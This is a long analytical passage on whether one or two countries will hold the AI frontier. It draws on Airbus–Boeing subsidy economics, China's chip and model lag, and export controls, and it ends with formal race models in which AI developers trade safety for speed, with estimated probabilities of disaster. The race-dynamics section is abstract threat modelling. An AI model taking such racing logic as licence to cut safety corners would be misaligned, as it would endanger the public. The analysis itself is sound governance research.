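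Practice matters as much as development cost. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied Lockheed's records of the labour that went into each of its 250 L-1011s. The 112th aircraft took 226,000 hours, about one-sixth as many as the first. Later aircraft took more hours again, which a simple learning curve can't explain. Lockheed's output had swung between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, and Benkard argues that experience drained away as workers left or changed jobs. He describes experience in month *t* as

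$$E_t = \delta E_{t-1} + q_{t-1}$$

where *q* is the number of aircraft made in a month and δ is the fraction of experience that survives from one month to the next. He estimates δ at 0.96, so only 61% survives a year. Doubling a company's experience cuts the labour per aircraft by 35–40%.

With steady output, experience settles at *q*/(1 − δ), or 25 times monthly production. A company that makes four aircraft a month then has four times the experience of one that makes one a month. At a 35% learning rate, the smaller company needs about 2.4 times as much labour per aircraft, and it never catches up while it stays small. A newcomer that matched the leader's output from the start would have 77% of the leader's experience after three years and need about 18% more labour per aircraft. Forgetting therefore shifts the advantage from companies with an old lead to those with large current output.

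Experience also carried over only partly to new versions. About 70% of production tasks overlapped between the standard L-1011 and a version with a shorter fuselage. Benkard treats this as an upper limit on how much experience carries over between entirely different aircraft.

### Paying to enter

In the 1980s the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed how a subsidy might shift profits from a foreign company to a domestic one. Suppose the market has room for only one profitable producer. Each cell gives invented profits, Boeing's first and Airbus's second.

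| | Airbus enters | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing enters | −10, −10 | 100, 0 |
| Boeing stays out | 0, 100 | 0, 0 |

If Boeing moves first, Airbus stays out. But if European governments promise Airbus 15 to enter, Airbus makes 5 even when Boeing competes, so it enters whatever Boeing does. Boeing would lose 10 by competing, so it stays out, and Airbus earns 115, including the subsidy. Europe's net gain is 100. The textbook chapter *High-Technology Export Subsidies* explains that such a subsidy benefits the exporting country if the extra profits exceed its cost.

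This strategy works only if the rival stays out of the market. Baldwin and Krugman estimate that the 767 was worth $6.3 billion to Boeing without competition from the Airbus A300 and $1.0 billion with it. Boeing still had no reason to stay out, so it entered the market.

### What the A300 cost and who paid

The two economists simulated competition between the Airbus A300 and the Boeing 767. In the simulation, each company pays $1.5 billion to develop its aircraft, and its production costs fall with experience. Airbus pays in 1974 but sells nothing until 1979, to reflect its slow start. Boeing enters in 1982, and both sell until 1998. The simulation reproduces the 1984 price of $50 million and Airbus's 39.6% share of that year's sales only if Airbus's production costs are 17% higher than Boeing's at the same level of experience.

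Baldwin and Krugman then took Airbus out of the simulation. Without it, Boeing charged $70 million in 1982 instead of $52 million. Their results, in billions of 1974 dollars and with future amounts discounted at 5% a year, give these effects of Airbus's entry:

| | Gain to buyers | Change in Boeing's profit | Cost of subsidy | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1.43 | – | −1.47 | −0.04 |
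| United States | 2.30 | −5.28 | – | −2.98 |
| Rest of the world | 1.81 | – | – | 1.81 |

Europe roughly broke even, because its gain from cheaper aircraft offset Airbus's losses. The world as a whole lost about $1.2 billion, partly because it paid to develop two similar aircraft. ITIF is therefore right that a second producer wastes money on duplicate development, but buyers everywhere still gained, because a monopolist would have charged them much more.

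Whether Europe gained or lost depends on small changes in the assumptions. At a 3% discount rate it gains about $0.6 billion, and at 10% it loses about $0.9 billion. If airlines respond less to price than the main case assumes, the subsidy falls to about $0.3 billion and the gain to European buyers rises to nearly $2 billion. Two economists who commented on the study raised larger doubts. Catherine Mann pointed out that McDonnell Douglas might have entered if Airbus had not, in which case Europe paid for competition it could have had without a subsidy. Richard Harris objected to treating Boeing as unsubsidised, given its close ties to the American military.

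The estimated subsidy of $1.47 billion (roughly $10 billion in 2026 prices) was far below the $10–12 billion that Boeing sometimes suggested, but the estimate covers only one aircraft. Governments paid for later ones too, mostly through loans that Airbus had to repay only if it made enough money.

In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to limit direct support to 33% of an aircraft's development cost and to ban production subsidies. In *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, Irwin and Pavcnik (2001) find that aircraft prices rose about 3.7% afterwards, after allowing for economic growth, oil prices, market concentration and the existing trend. That is consistent with a 5% increase in the cost of making each aircraft. The increase was about the same for Airbus and Boeing. They caution that nobody can be sure the agreement caused it, but the timing suggests that subsidies had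 been holding prices down for airlines everywhere.

Public money did not guarantee good choices. European governments were expected to pay about a third of the $12 billion needed to develop the A380, a very large Airbus. Irwin and Pavcnik predicted that the A380 would take more sales from Airbus's other wide-body jets than from the Boeing 747. Airbus stopped making it in 2021 because too few airlines wanted it.

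### Half a century later

European governments waited about nine years for Airbus to make substantial sales and 33 years for it to deliver more aircraft than Boeing. Airbus was founded in 1970 and delivered its first A300 in 1974, but it delivered only 57 in the first five years. Large sales began in 1979. It entered the bigger market for single-aisle aircraft with the A320 in 1988, and first passed Boeing in deliveries in 2003.

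Boeing became the only remaining American producer of large aircraft when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. In 2025 Airbus delivered 793 aircraft and Boeing 600, The National (2026) reports. If these two companies are counted as the whole market, Airbus has 57% and Boeing 43%, for a concentration index of about 5,100, close to the 5,000 that two equal producers would give. However, Boeing won more net orders in 2025, with 1,173 to Airbus's 889, the first time it had led in orders that decade.

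The gap in deliveries has narrowed a little in 2026. Airbus delivered 621 aircraft in the first ten months, or about 62 a month, according to Orient Aviation's *Airbus reports 74 deliveries for October* (2026). Boeing (2026) delivered 314 in the first half, or about 52 a month. At those rates, Airbus accounts for 54% of the two companies' combined deliveries.

Having only two producers hasn't kept margins high. Leaving out learning effects, Irwin and Pavcnik estimate that the margin between price and cost on wide-bodies fell from 36% of the price in the early 1970s to 15% in the late 1990s. But airlines face long waits. Airbus had 8,754 aircraft on order at the end of 2025, eleven years of work at that year's pace (Airbus 2026), so an airline that wants aircraft sooner has a reason to consider a third maker.

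### China's attempt

The state-owned company COMAC is trying to become that third maker. Its C919 competes with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. COMAC delivered the first one in December 2022 and had delivered 43 by the end of September 2026, all to Chinese airlines, according to *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The C919 flew its first international route, from Beijing to Ulaanbaatar, in August 2026.

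This is less than one aircraft a month, while Airbus delivers about 50 from the A320 family. By Benkard's reasoning, COMAC can't get its labour costs close to Airbus's, however long it produces at that rate. But Airbus began just as slowly, delivering 42 A300s in its first four calendar years. The comparison makes COMAC look somewhat better than it should, because single-aisle aircraft like COMAC's normally sell in much larger numbers than wide-bodies like the A300.

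COMAC is more vulnerable than Airbus ever was to foreign governments restricting its supply of parts. The C919's engines come from CFM International, a joint venture between America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran, and many of its electronic systems are also Western. CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* reports that COMAC's deliveries fell 35% in 2026 as US-China trade tensions restricted its access to engines and avionics. Chinese replacements would make COMAC less vulnerable to such restrictions, but CAPA warns that they could also make it harder to win the confidence of foreign airlines.

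Those airlines mostly want approval from a Western safety regulator first. Chen's *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (2026) reports that European test pilots had found no major hardware problems by July 2026. But flight tests are part of the third of four certification steps, and the article's sources did not expect approval soon.

China's home market gives it some bargaining power. Slow European approval of the C919 has reportedly delayed Airbus deliveries in China, according to NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026). Airbus has also invested in the country. In September 2026 it delivered the first A320neo from its second assembly line in Tianjin, according to AirPro News' *Airbus Delivers First A320neo From Second Tianjin Assembly Line* (2026). The customer was China Eastern, which also has the most C919s. China therefore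 assembles many aircraft without having a company that can compete with the leaders, just as a country may have many data centers without having a leading AI developer.

### Software behind a closed border

Like AI models, software is expensive to create but cheap to copy and deliver abroad. Many platforms also have strong network effects, so a leading platform can take over foreign markets quickly if governments let it.

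Europe relies heavily on American software companies. Google handles most internet searches in Europe, and nearly all European smartphones run Google's Android or Apple's iOS. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply most of Europe's cloud computing. European cloud companies have increased their sales but lost much of their share of the European market because the American companies grew faster. Europe also lost an early lead in smartphones. Finland's Nokia was the world's largest smartphone maker until 2011, the year it decided to replace its own operating system with Microsoft's.

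China blocked Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in 2009. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010 and redirected users to its Hong Kong site, which the Chinese government later blocked too. Foreign cloud companies must work through local partners in mainland China. Baidu in search, Tencent in messaging and Alibaba in shopping and cloud computing became very large while serving mainly Chinese customers.

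As with AI models, measuring concentration by company hides this division between countries. Akimitsu puts the concentration index for cloud platforms at 1,410, about what seven companies of equal size would produce. But if American companies together had 60% of that market, they alone would add 3,600 points to an index by country.

Mobile operating systems are an exception to the pattern of protection. China let in the iPhone, and most Chinese phone makers built their products on Android, whose basic code is free. American restrictions then cut Huawei's new phones off from Google's apps, in effect acting as a Chinese import barrier would have, and Huawei released its own system, HarmonyOS, in 2019.

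### Was it protection?

China had many engineers, plenty of capital (some of it foreign), and a huge number of internet users who shared a written language. Some of its companies also beat American rivals that were free to compete. Baidu was ahead of Google in Chinese search before Google left. eBay entered China early and lost to Alibaba's Taobao, and Uber sold its Chinese business to its local rival Didi in 2016 after heavy losses.

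South Korea is evidence that a country can keep its own platforms without blocking foreign companies or having a very large population. Google has been free to operate there, yet Korea's Naver remained a leading search engine and Kakao the leading messaging service. Both suited Korean users well and were established early.

Blocking foreign products is not enough either. Iran blocks many American platforms, but its replacements have few users abroad. India tried a narrower measure in June 2020, when it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. Indian video apps gained users for a while, but Instagram and YouTube, both American-owned, took much of the audience. Banning one foreign supplier can move customers to another. If India or the European Union banned Chinese AI models, American developers would probably gain most.

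Protection probably made the largest difference in social media and video, where the American platforms were already strong and users had little reason to switch. In shopping and taxi services, Chinese companies could win without protection. A large market and skilled people then let the protected companies become strong. These causes are hard to separate further because China is the only very large country that shut out most American platforms, and it did so while its economy was growing extremely fast.

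### Software companies that grew without protection

Europe has successful software companies. Five former IBM employees founded SAP in Germany in 1972, and companies around the world use its programs to manage accounts, stock and payroll. Replacing such a system is expensive because a company's daily procedures depend on it, so SAP's early customers tended to stay. Spotify, founded in Stockholm in 2006, leads the world in music streaming even though Apple, Google and Amazon offer competing services.

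Neither company had to beat the American platforms at their main business. Spotify still reaches most of its listeners through phones that run Apple's or Google's software. A European company could similarly build an excellent AI product for hospitals or factories on top of an American model. But because of economies of scope, a niche may protect a company less in AI than it did in music.

India's software industry took another route, with companies such as Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys selling programmers' work to foreign clients. Wages are their main cost, and they don't need to recover a huge investment from each product, so India's lower wages gave them a significant advantage. This is a poor model for frontier AI, where chips cost more than staff. AI systems can also now do much of the programming those companies sell.

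### What each industry predicts for AI

The history of large aircraft suggests that a group of rich countries could reach the frontier of AI if it funded development for long enough. The history of software suggests that countries with open markets will use American AI, while China keeps its own developers. The two predictions are the same for the United States and China but differ for Europe.

The economic case for a European AI developer is weaker than the case for Airbus was. In Baldwin and Krugman's study, nearly all the benefit came from turning a monopoly into a market with two sellers. In the kind of competition they assume, with *n* equal companies, the price is

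$$P = \frac{c}{1-\frac{1}{nE}}$$

where *c* is the cost of one more unit and *E* is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises 1%. Setting *E* at 2, as they do, a second company lowers the price by a third, from 2*c* to 1.33*c*. A fourth lowers it by about 5% and a tenth by 0.6%. Akimitsu's index for the use of AI models is 1,150, equivalent to about nine equal providers. Even if only three developers compete at the very top, a European one would do little for prices. Its value would lie in keeping access if the American government cut Europe off, a danger that European airlines hardly had to consider in 1970.

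Airbus also had more time to catch up than a new AI developer would. A successful airliner stays in production for about twenty years, so a newcomer could spend years matching a design that barely changed. In the simulation, five years passed between Airbus's investment and its first sales. If a leading AI developer doubled its compute every year, it would have 32 times as much after five years. OpenAI's compute has recently quadrupled each year.

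The cost of developing an airliner rose about tenfold, before inflation, over the more than thirty years between the A300 and the 787. At a fourfold yearly increase, spending on compute rises tenfold in about 20 months, or about two years if chips get cheaper. The entire A300 subsidy, in 2026 prices, would pay for about ten weeks of the compute that OpenAI planned to buy in 2026. A government that sets aside a fixed sum for AI may end up with only enough to compete at the previous year's frontier.

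Copying helps newcomers more in AI than in aircraft, because a model can be downloaded. A finished model also doesn't lose its abilities over time. But the people who know how to train one can leave, as Lockheed's workers did, and a laboratory that lost its funding from one budget to the next would have trouble recovering. Steady funding would therefore matter in AI as it did in aircraft, though the skills belong to hundreds of people instead of thousands.

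Military interest could push governments to pay far more than the commercial case justifies. European governments defended Airbus's subsidies by arguing that defence contracts subsidised American aircraft makers. Benkard points out that this argument depends partly on how much of what workers learn on military aircraft helps them build civil ones, and his results suggest it may not be much. In AI the transfer is nearly complete, because the same general model can write software for a bank or plan operations for an army. Defence spending on AI therefore supports a country's commercial developers more directly than fighter jet orders supported Boeing's airliners. Military interest also gives the leading country a stronger reason to withhold what a follower needs, as COMAC has found with its engines.

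## One country or two: whether China can stay at the frontier

China's AI developers depend on foreign chips much as COMAC depends on foreign engines. People who expect the frontier to end up in one country think this dependence will leave Chinese developers further and further behind. People who expect two countries think China will stay a few months behind for years. The dispute is about the lag, which is the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and appearing in a Chinese model.

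### Measuring the lag

The simplest way to measure China's lag is to take a Chinese model's score on a test and find out when an American model first scored as well. A single test can mislead, so Epoch AI combines many into the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

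Measuring China's lag by matching models with similar scores is inexact because scores rise in jumps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese model scores 150 in June, and that American models scored 148 the previous October and 153 in January. The lag is eight months if we match the Chinese model to the October model and five if we match it to the January one. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's scores. In the example, a straight line between the two American models passes 150 in early November, which gives a lag of about seven months.

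The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A seven-month lag equals about 8 points at the faster rate and 3.5 at the slower one. If progress speeds up again and China stays seven months behind, its models will be weaker by a wider margin.

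The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and uses the results to jointly estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. In cyber skills it matched an American model from February, a lag of four months.

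The individual scores, in percent, show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest (public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in real software (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
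| Exploiting flaws in a browser engine (public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 looks level with the American models on the first two tests and far behind on the last two. Developers can train towards public tests, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that public scores directly affect Z.ai's share price, though it describes this practice as standard across the industry. But the browser test is also public, and GLM-5.2 is still far behind on it. The difficulty of the tests probably explains more of the pattern than tuning does, since the mathematics contest is now too easy to separate strong models.

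### The trend through late 2026

Reports of near parity mostly compare scores by percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites Stanford HAI's figure of a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's figures of 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of about 3%. These figures can't be combined into one trend because they come from different comparisons, and percentage gaps shrink anyway as both countries' models approach the maximum score.

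Measured in months, the gap has changed less. CAISI put it at eight months in April and six in June, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model, six to seven months behind in cyber skills. These estimates are all close to the average since 2023. According to Epoch AI, a separate comparison finds the best open-weight models only four months behind closed ones since January 2026, but also 8 index points behind. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months, so the same index can support an estimate of either four or seven months.

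The lag also varies by use. Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a Chinese analysis from June, finds that Chinese models have roughly caught up in Chinese conversation and in small models that run on a personal computer, and have come close in reading documents and generating video. Long, complex programming tasks matter most for automating AI research, and the analysis estimates that Chinese models will take another one or two years to catch up on them, because they lose track of information or get stuck more often.

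By late November, American restrictions on foreign data centers and new blocks on distillation had delayed major Chinese model releases, including GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months. A nine-month lag would be longer than the summer's but within the range since 2023.

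### Models that developers hold back

All these measurements depend on models that outsiders can test. Release dates understate the lag if American developers keep finished models private for longer than Chinese developers do. For example, if the Americans waited four months and the Chinese waited one, a measured lag of seven months would mean a lag of ten months in what each side can build.

Leaving out one strong model can make the measured gap much smaller. On the browser test, GLM-5.2 is 36 percentage points behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview but only 19 behind GPT-5.5, the next best model. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the gap is hidden at any given time, so the published lag is better read as a minimum.

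The lag also depends on what American developers do. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capabilities China develops with its own compute, people and data from those it gets from the United States through, for example, smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. They ask what the gap would be if American developers slowed down. Some of China's progress would presumably slow too, because there would be less to copy. A seven-month lag therefore doesn't mean that China would catch up after a seven-month American pause.

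### The case that the gap will widen

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, each almost seven times as powerful on paper. In H100-equivalents, that is 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates. Google's chips widen the gap. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

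The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production shows how little of this memory China makes itself:

| Memory used | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled by 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
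| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The stockpile should run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, it could make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it can produce nearly 200 times as much compute as Huawei could from Chinese HBM alone. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in HBM supply falls to 11 times, but its lead in compute per gigabyte rises to 9 times, for an overall gap of about 100 times.

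China can therefore expand its memory production very quickly and still be far behind. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* gives a more optimistic forecast, in which China catches up in advanced memory in 2028. Even if that closed the whole 11-fold gap in memory, the nine-fold gap in processors would still leave Huawei at 11% of Nvidia's output. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei's output in 2030 is 12–18% of Nvidia's projected output for 2028.

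These figures leave out chips from other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, which compete with Huawei for the same memory. They also overstate the gap for some work, such as running models for users, which often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

By a rough calculation, if leading developers quadruple their compute every year, China's current disadvantage of about seven to one is a lag of 17 months, and Chinese developers make up more than half of that by other means. A disadvantage of 25 to one, like Huawei's in 2026, would be a compute lag of 28 months. If Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips and made up the same proportion of the lag as now, their models would be about 12 months behind. At 100 to one, the compute lag would be 40 months and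 their models would be about 17 months behind.

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows the same gap at a single site. Epoch AI estimates that it has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger site cost $6.4 billion and holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, and projects that this will rise to 141,000 in early 2028. That is growth of about three-quarters in over a year, while the amount of new AI compute sold worldwide is doubling every nine months.

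China's other weakness is money. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, but CAISI reports that it was only $105 million in 2025, when OpenAI spent about 150 times that amount on compute. The home-market effect depends on how much customers spend rather than how many there are. By that standard, China's protected market is still small, and its developers have to fund most of the fixed cost of a frontier model from other sources.

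### Smuggled chips

Chinese developers already have more compute than legal imports and domestic production can explain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Smuggled chips would be about a third of the AI compute in China at the median, about a fifth at the low end, and more than half at the high end.

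The estimate draws partly on indictments and news investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents leaving legitimate supply chains. Most come from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed. Courts have not yet tested many of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The estimate also uses reporting on the number of sellers inside China and the size of their deals. Its range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI considers it plausible that anywhere from 10% to 80% has been detected.

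Customs records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Smuggling has mattered a great deal to China, but it has not come close to closing the compute gap. The median estimate of the total compute smuggled through 2025 is about three-quarters of what Huawei will make in 2026. Smuggled high-bandwidth memory could also help. But even if Huawei obtained ten times as much of it through smuggling as from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would make only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

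### The case for a lasting second place

China can stay close to the frontier without matching American compute. With far fewer chips, it has trailed by seven months on average since 2023. Its progress also doesn't depend on one company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading developers with dozens of capable Chinese ones that take turns releasing the country's best model. Because they release models at different times, the national lag stays short even when individual developers slow down.

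The chip shortage has also pushed Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes how they handle many users' requests together and split the work of answering between different groups of chips. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its current large system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, and it plans one with 8,192. Running more chips for the same work takes more electricity, but electricity is likely to limit China less than the United States.

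A forecaster commenting on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives this as one of two reasons China could overtake the United States after 2030. The other is that China might by then make its own advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI also doubts that China will make them before 2030, so both could be right if the gap widens for several years and then narrows.

The Chinese state can pay for some of the AI development that customer revenue doesn't cover. According to King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?*, China's new national venture fund has about $138 billion for AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and similar fields. That would cover less than three years of compute at the rate OpenAI planned to spend in 2026, and many industries will share it. Provincial governments and state-owned companies add their own funds, but American private investment in AI is still about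 12 times China's.

Training on Chinese chips is the least certain part of this case. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that developers have since begun to train models on Chinese chips as well as run finished ones on them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. Chinese developers will probably keep preferring Western chips for at least a few years, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, but they can use Chinese ones at a higher cost when they have to.

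Chinese open-weight models are also popular abroad. They accounted for about 66% of activity on one platform, OpenRouter, in July 2026, and Huxiu cites a figure of about 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year, though developers earn nothing from a download. This popularity attracts outside programmers who improve the software around the models, but it hasn't yet brought in enough money to pay for a frontier training run.

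### How export controls work in both directions

American controls on finished chips slow Chinese developers, but they also lead those developers to buy from Huawei. Huawei expects to earn $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Those sales help pay its fixed costs and give its suppliers manufacturing experience. In memory chips, each doubling of experience has cut costs by about a fifth. Huawei's software improves too, because developers who have to use its chips find faults that Huawei can fix.

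Controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit how much Huawei can gain from this, because more orders don't help if it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The subsidy effect is therefore a strong argument against chip controls only if Chinese suppliers can eventually overcome those limits.

Selling more American chips to China would take customers from Huawei but help Chinese AI developers immediately. In December 2025 the American government announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever approved for China. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them would provide more computing power than Huawei's whole output for 2026. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* for keeping export controls because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as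 Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic has called for tighter controls. Anthropic would benefit from them because it competes with Chinese developers.

Huawei would keep some protection even if the United States dropped its controls. China restricted imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, after the United States lifted its own restrictions on it in July 2025.

### The rules in December 2026

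The controls have tightened and loosened several times since 2022. The main ones are:

| Item | American policy |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's most advanced chips | Controlled since October 2022, more tightly since October 2023 |
| H20 chips | Licence required from April 2025; restrictions lifted in July 2025 |
| H200 chips | Sales approved in December 2025, but shipments stalled in the first half of 2026 |
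| High-bandwidth memory | Controlled since December 2024 |
| Advanced lithography machines | Sales to China restricted |
| Compute in data centers outside China | Generally open to Chinese customers in April 2026; restricted by late November |

The newest restriction may matter most in the short term, because renting abroad had given Chinese developers legal access to chips they couldn't import. Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases. It expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all its foreign compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Going from six months to 12 would raise the average age of Moonshot's newest model from three months to six, adding three months to its average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before.

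The US government may also restrict the models themselves. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the administration appeared to be considering rules for open-weight models.

### What would favour each forecast

The evidence for a widening gap in compute is much stronger than the evidence for a widening gap in models. Chinese developers have kept the second gap fairly steady while relying on smuggled chips, foreign data centers, stockpiled memory and distillation, and in late 2026 all four were running out or under pressure. A lag of nine months to a year during 2027 therefore seems more likely than parity. Whether it keeps growing after that depends on things that outsiders can observe:

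| Observation | Favours one country | Favours two |
|---|---|---|
| Lag on difficult or private tests | Passes a year and keeps growing | Stays between four and nine months |
| Time between major Chinese releases | A year or more | About six months |
| Chips used for training | Leading developers still need Nvidia's | Developers train near-frontier models entirely on Chinese chips |
| Huawei's output from Chinese memory in 2028 | About 1% of Nvidia's | Several times that |
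| Chinese AI revenue relative to OpenAI's and Anthropic's | 10% or less | A share that rises each year |
| Progress after American developers block distillation | Slows sharply | Continues at a similar pace |

Release dates and difficult tests should give the earliest evidence, during 2027, but the forecast for memory can't be checked until 2028. The strongest sign of a lasting second place would be a Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips, if it also did well on tests its developer had never seen. Higher scores on easy public tests, or a larger share of OpenRouter usage, would be weak evidence either way.

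## The view that fewer countries make safety easier to coordinate

People who welcome a frontier with only one or two countries think that so few governments would find it easier to agree on a rule that binds every AI developer, and to enforce it. Developers are racing to be first, so each gains by spending less time or effort on safety. A government that slows only its own developers risks letting foreign ones overtake them. Under a shared rule, they could all slow down without anyone falling behind.

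### The case for small numbers

The simplest reason is that fewer governments have to agree. Two governments form one pair, but six form 15, and a quarrel within any of those can hold up the rest.

With fewer parties, each also bears more of a shared loss. Suppose a party can gain 10 by speeding up, but this adds 30 to an expected loss that all parties share equally. With two parties, it would bear 15 of the extra loss, so it holds back. With six, it would bear only 5, so it speeds up, even though the group loses more than it gains.

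Cheating should also be easier to detect, because a government with a single rival can direct all its intelligence work at one country and knows whom to blame if it finds signs of forbidden research.

Governments can also bind every company inside their borders by law, which companies can't do to each other. Suppose one, two or six countries have six frontier laboratories between them, with the same number in each country:

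| Countries | Labs in each | National laws needed | Agreements between pairs of governments | Each country's share of an equally shared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | all of it |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | one half |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 15 | one sixth |

Six governments could sign one joint treaty instead of 15 separate ones, but each would still have five others to watch.

### Race models with more teams

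Formal models of races mostly support the idea that more competitors mean more danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, ability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

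A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so recklessness can make up half of the widest possible gap in ability when μ is 2, but only a tenth of it when μ is 10. With *e* at 1, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

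| What each team knows about ability | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, six teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, six teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about itself | 0% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own | 33% | 71% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 72% | 10% | 25% |

Going from two teams to six usually raises the risk. When every team knows everyone's ability, the risk rises because the top two of six teams tend to be closer in ability than two teams alone would be, and a leader with a smaller lead takes less care. A leader that is ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

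More teams make the race safer in one case, where each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than recklessness. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a six-team race is less likely to be weak than the winner of a two-team race.

Enmity can cancel the benefit of small numbers. When teams know nothing about ability, the probability of disaster is

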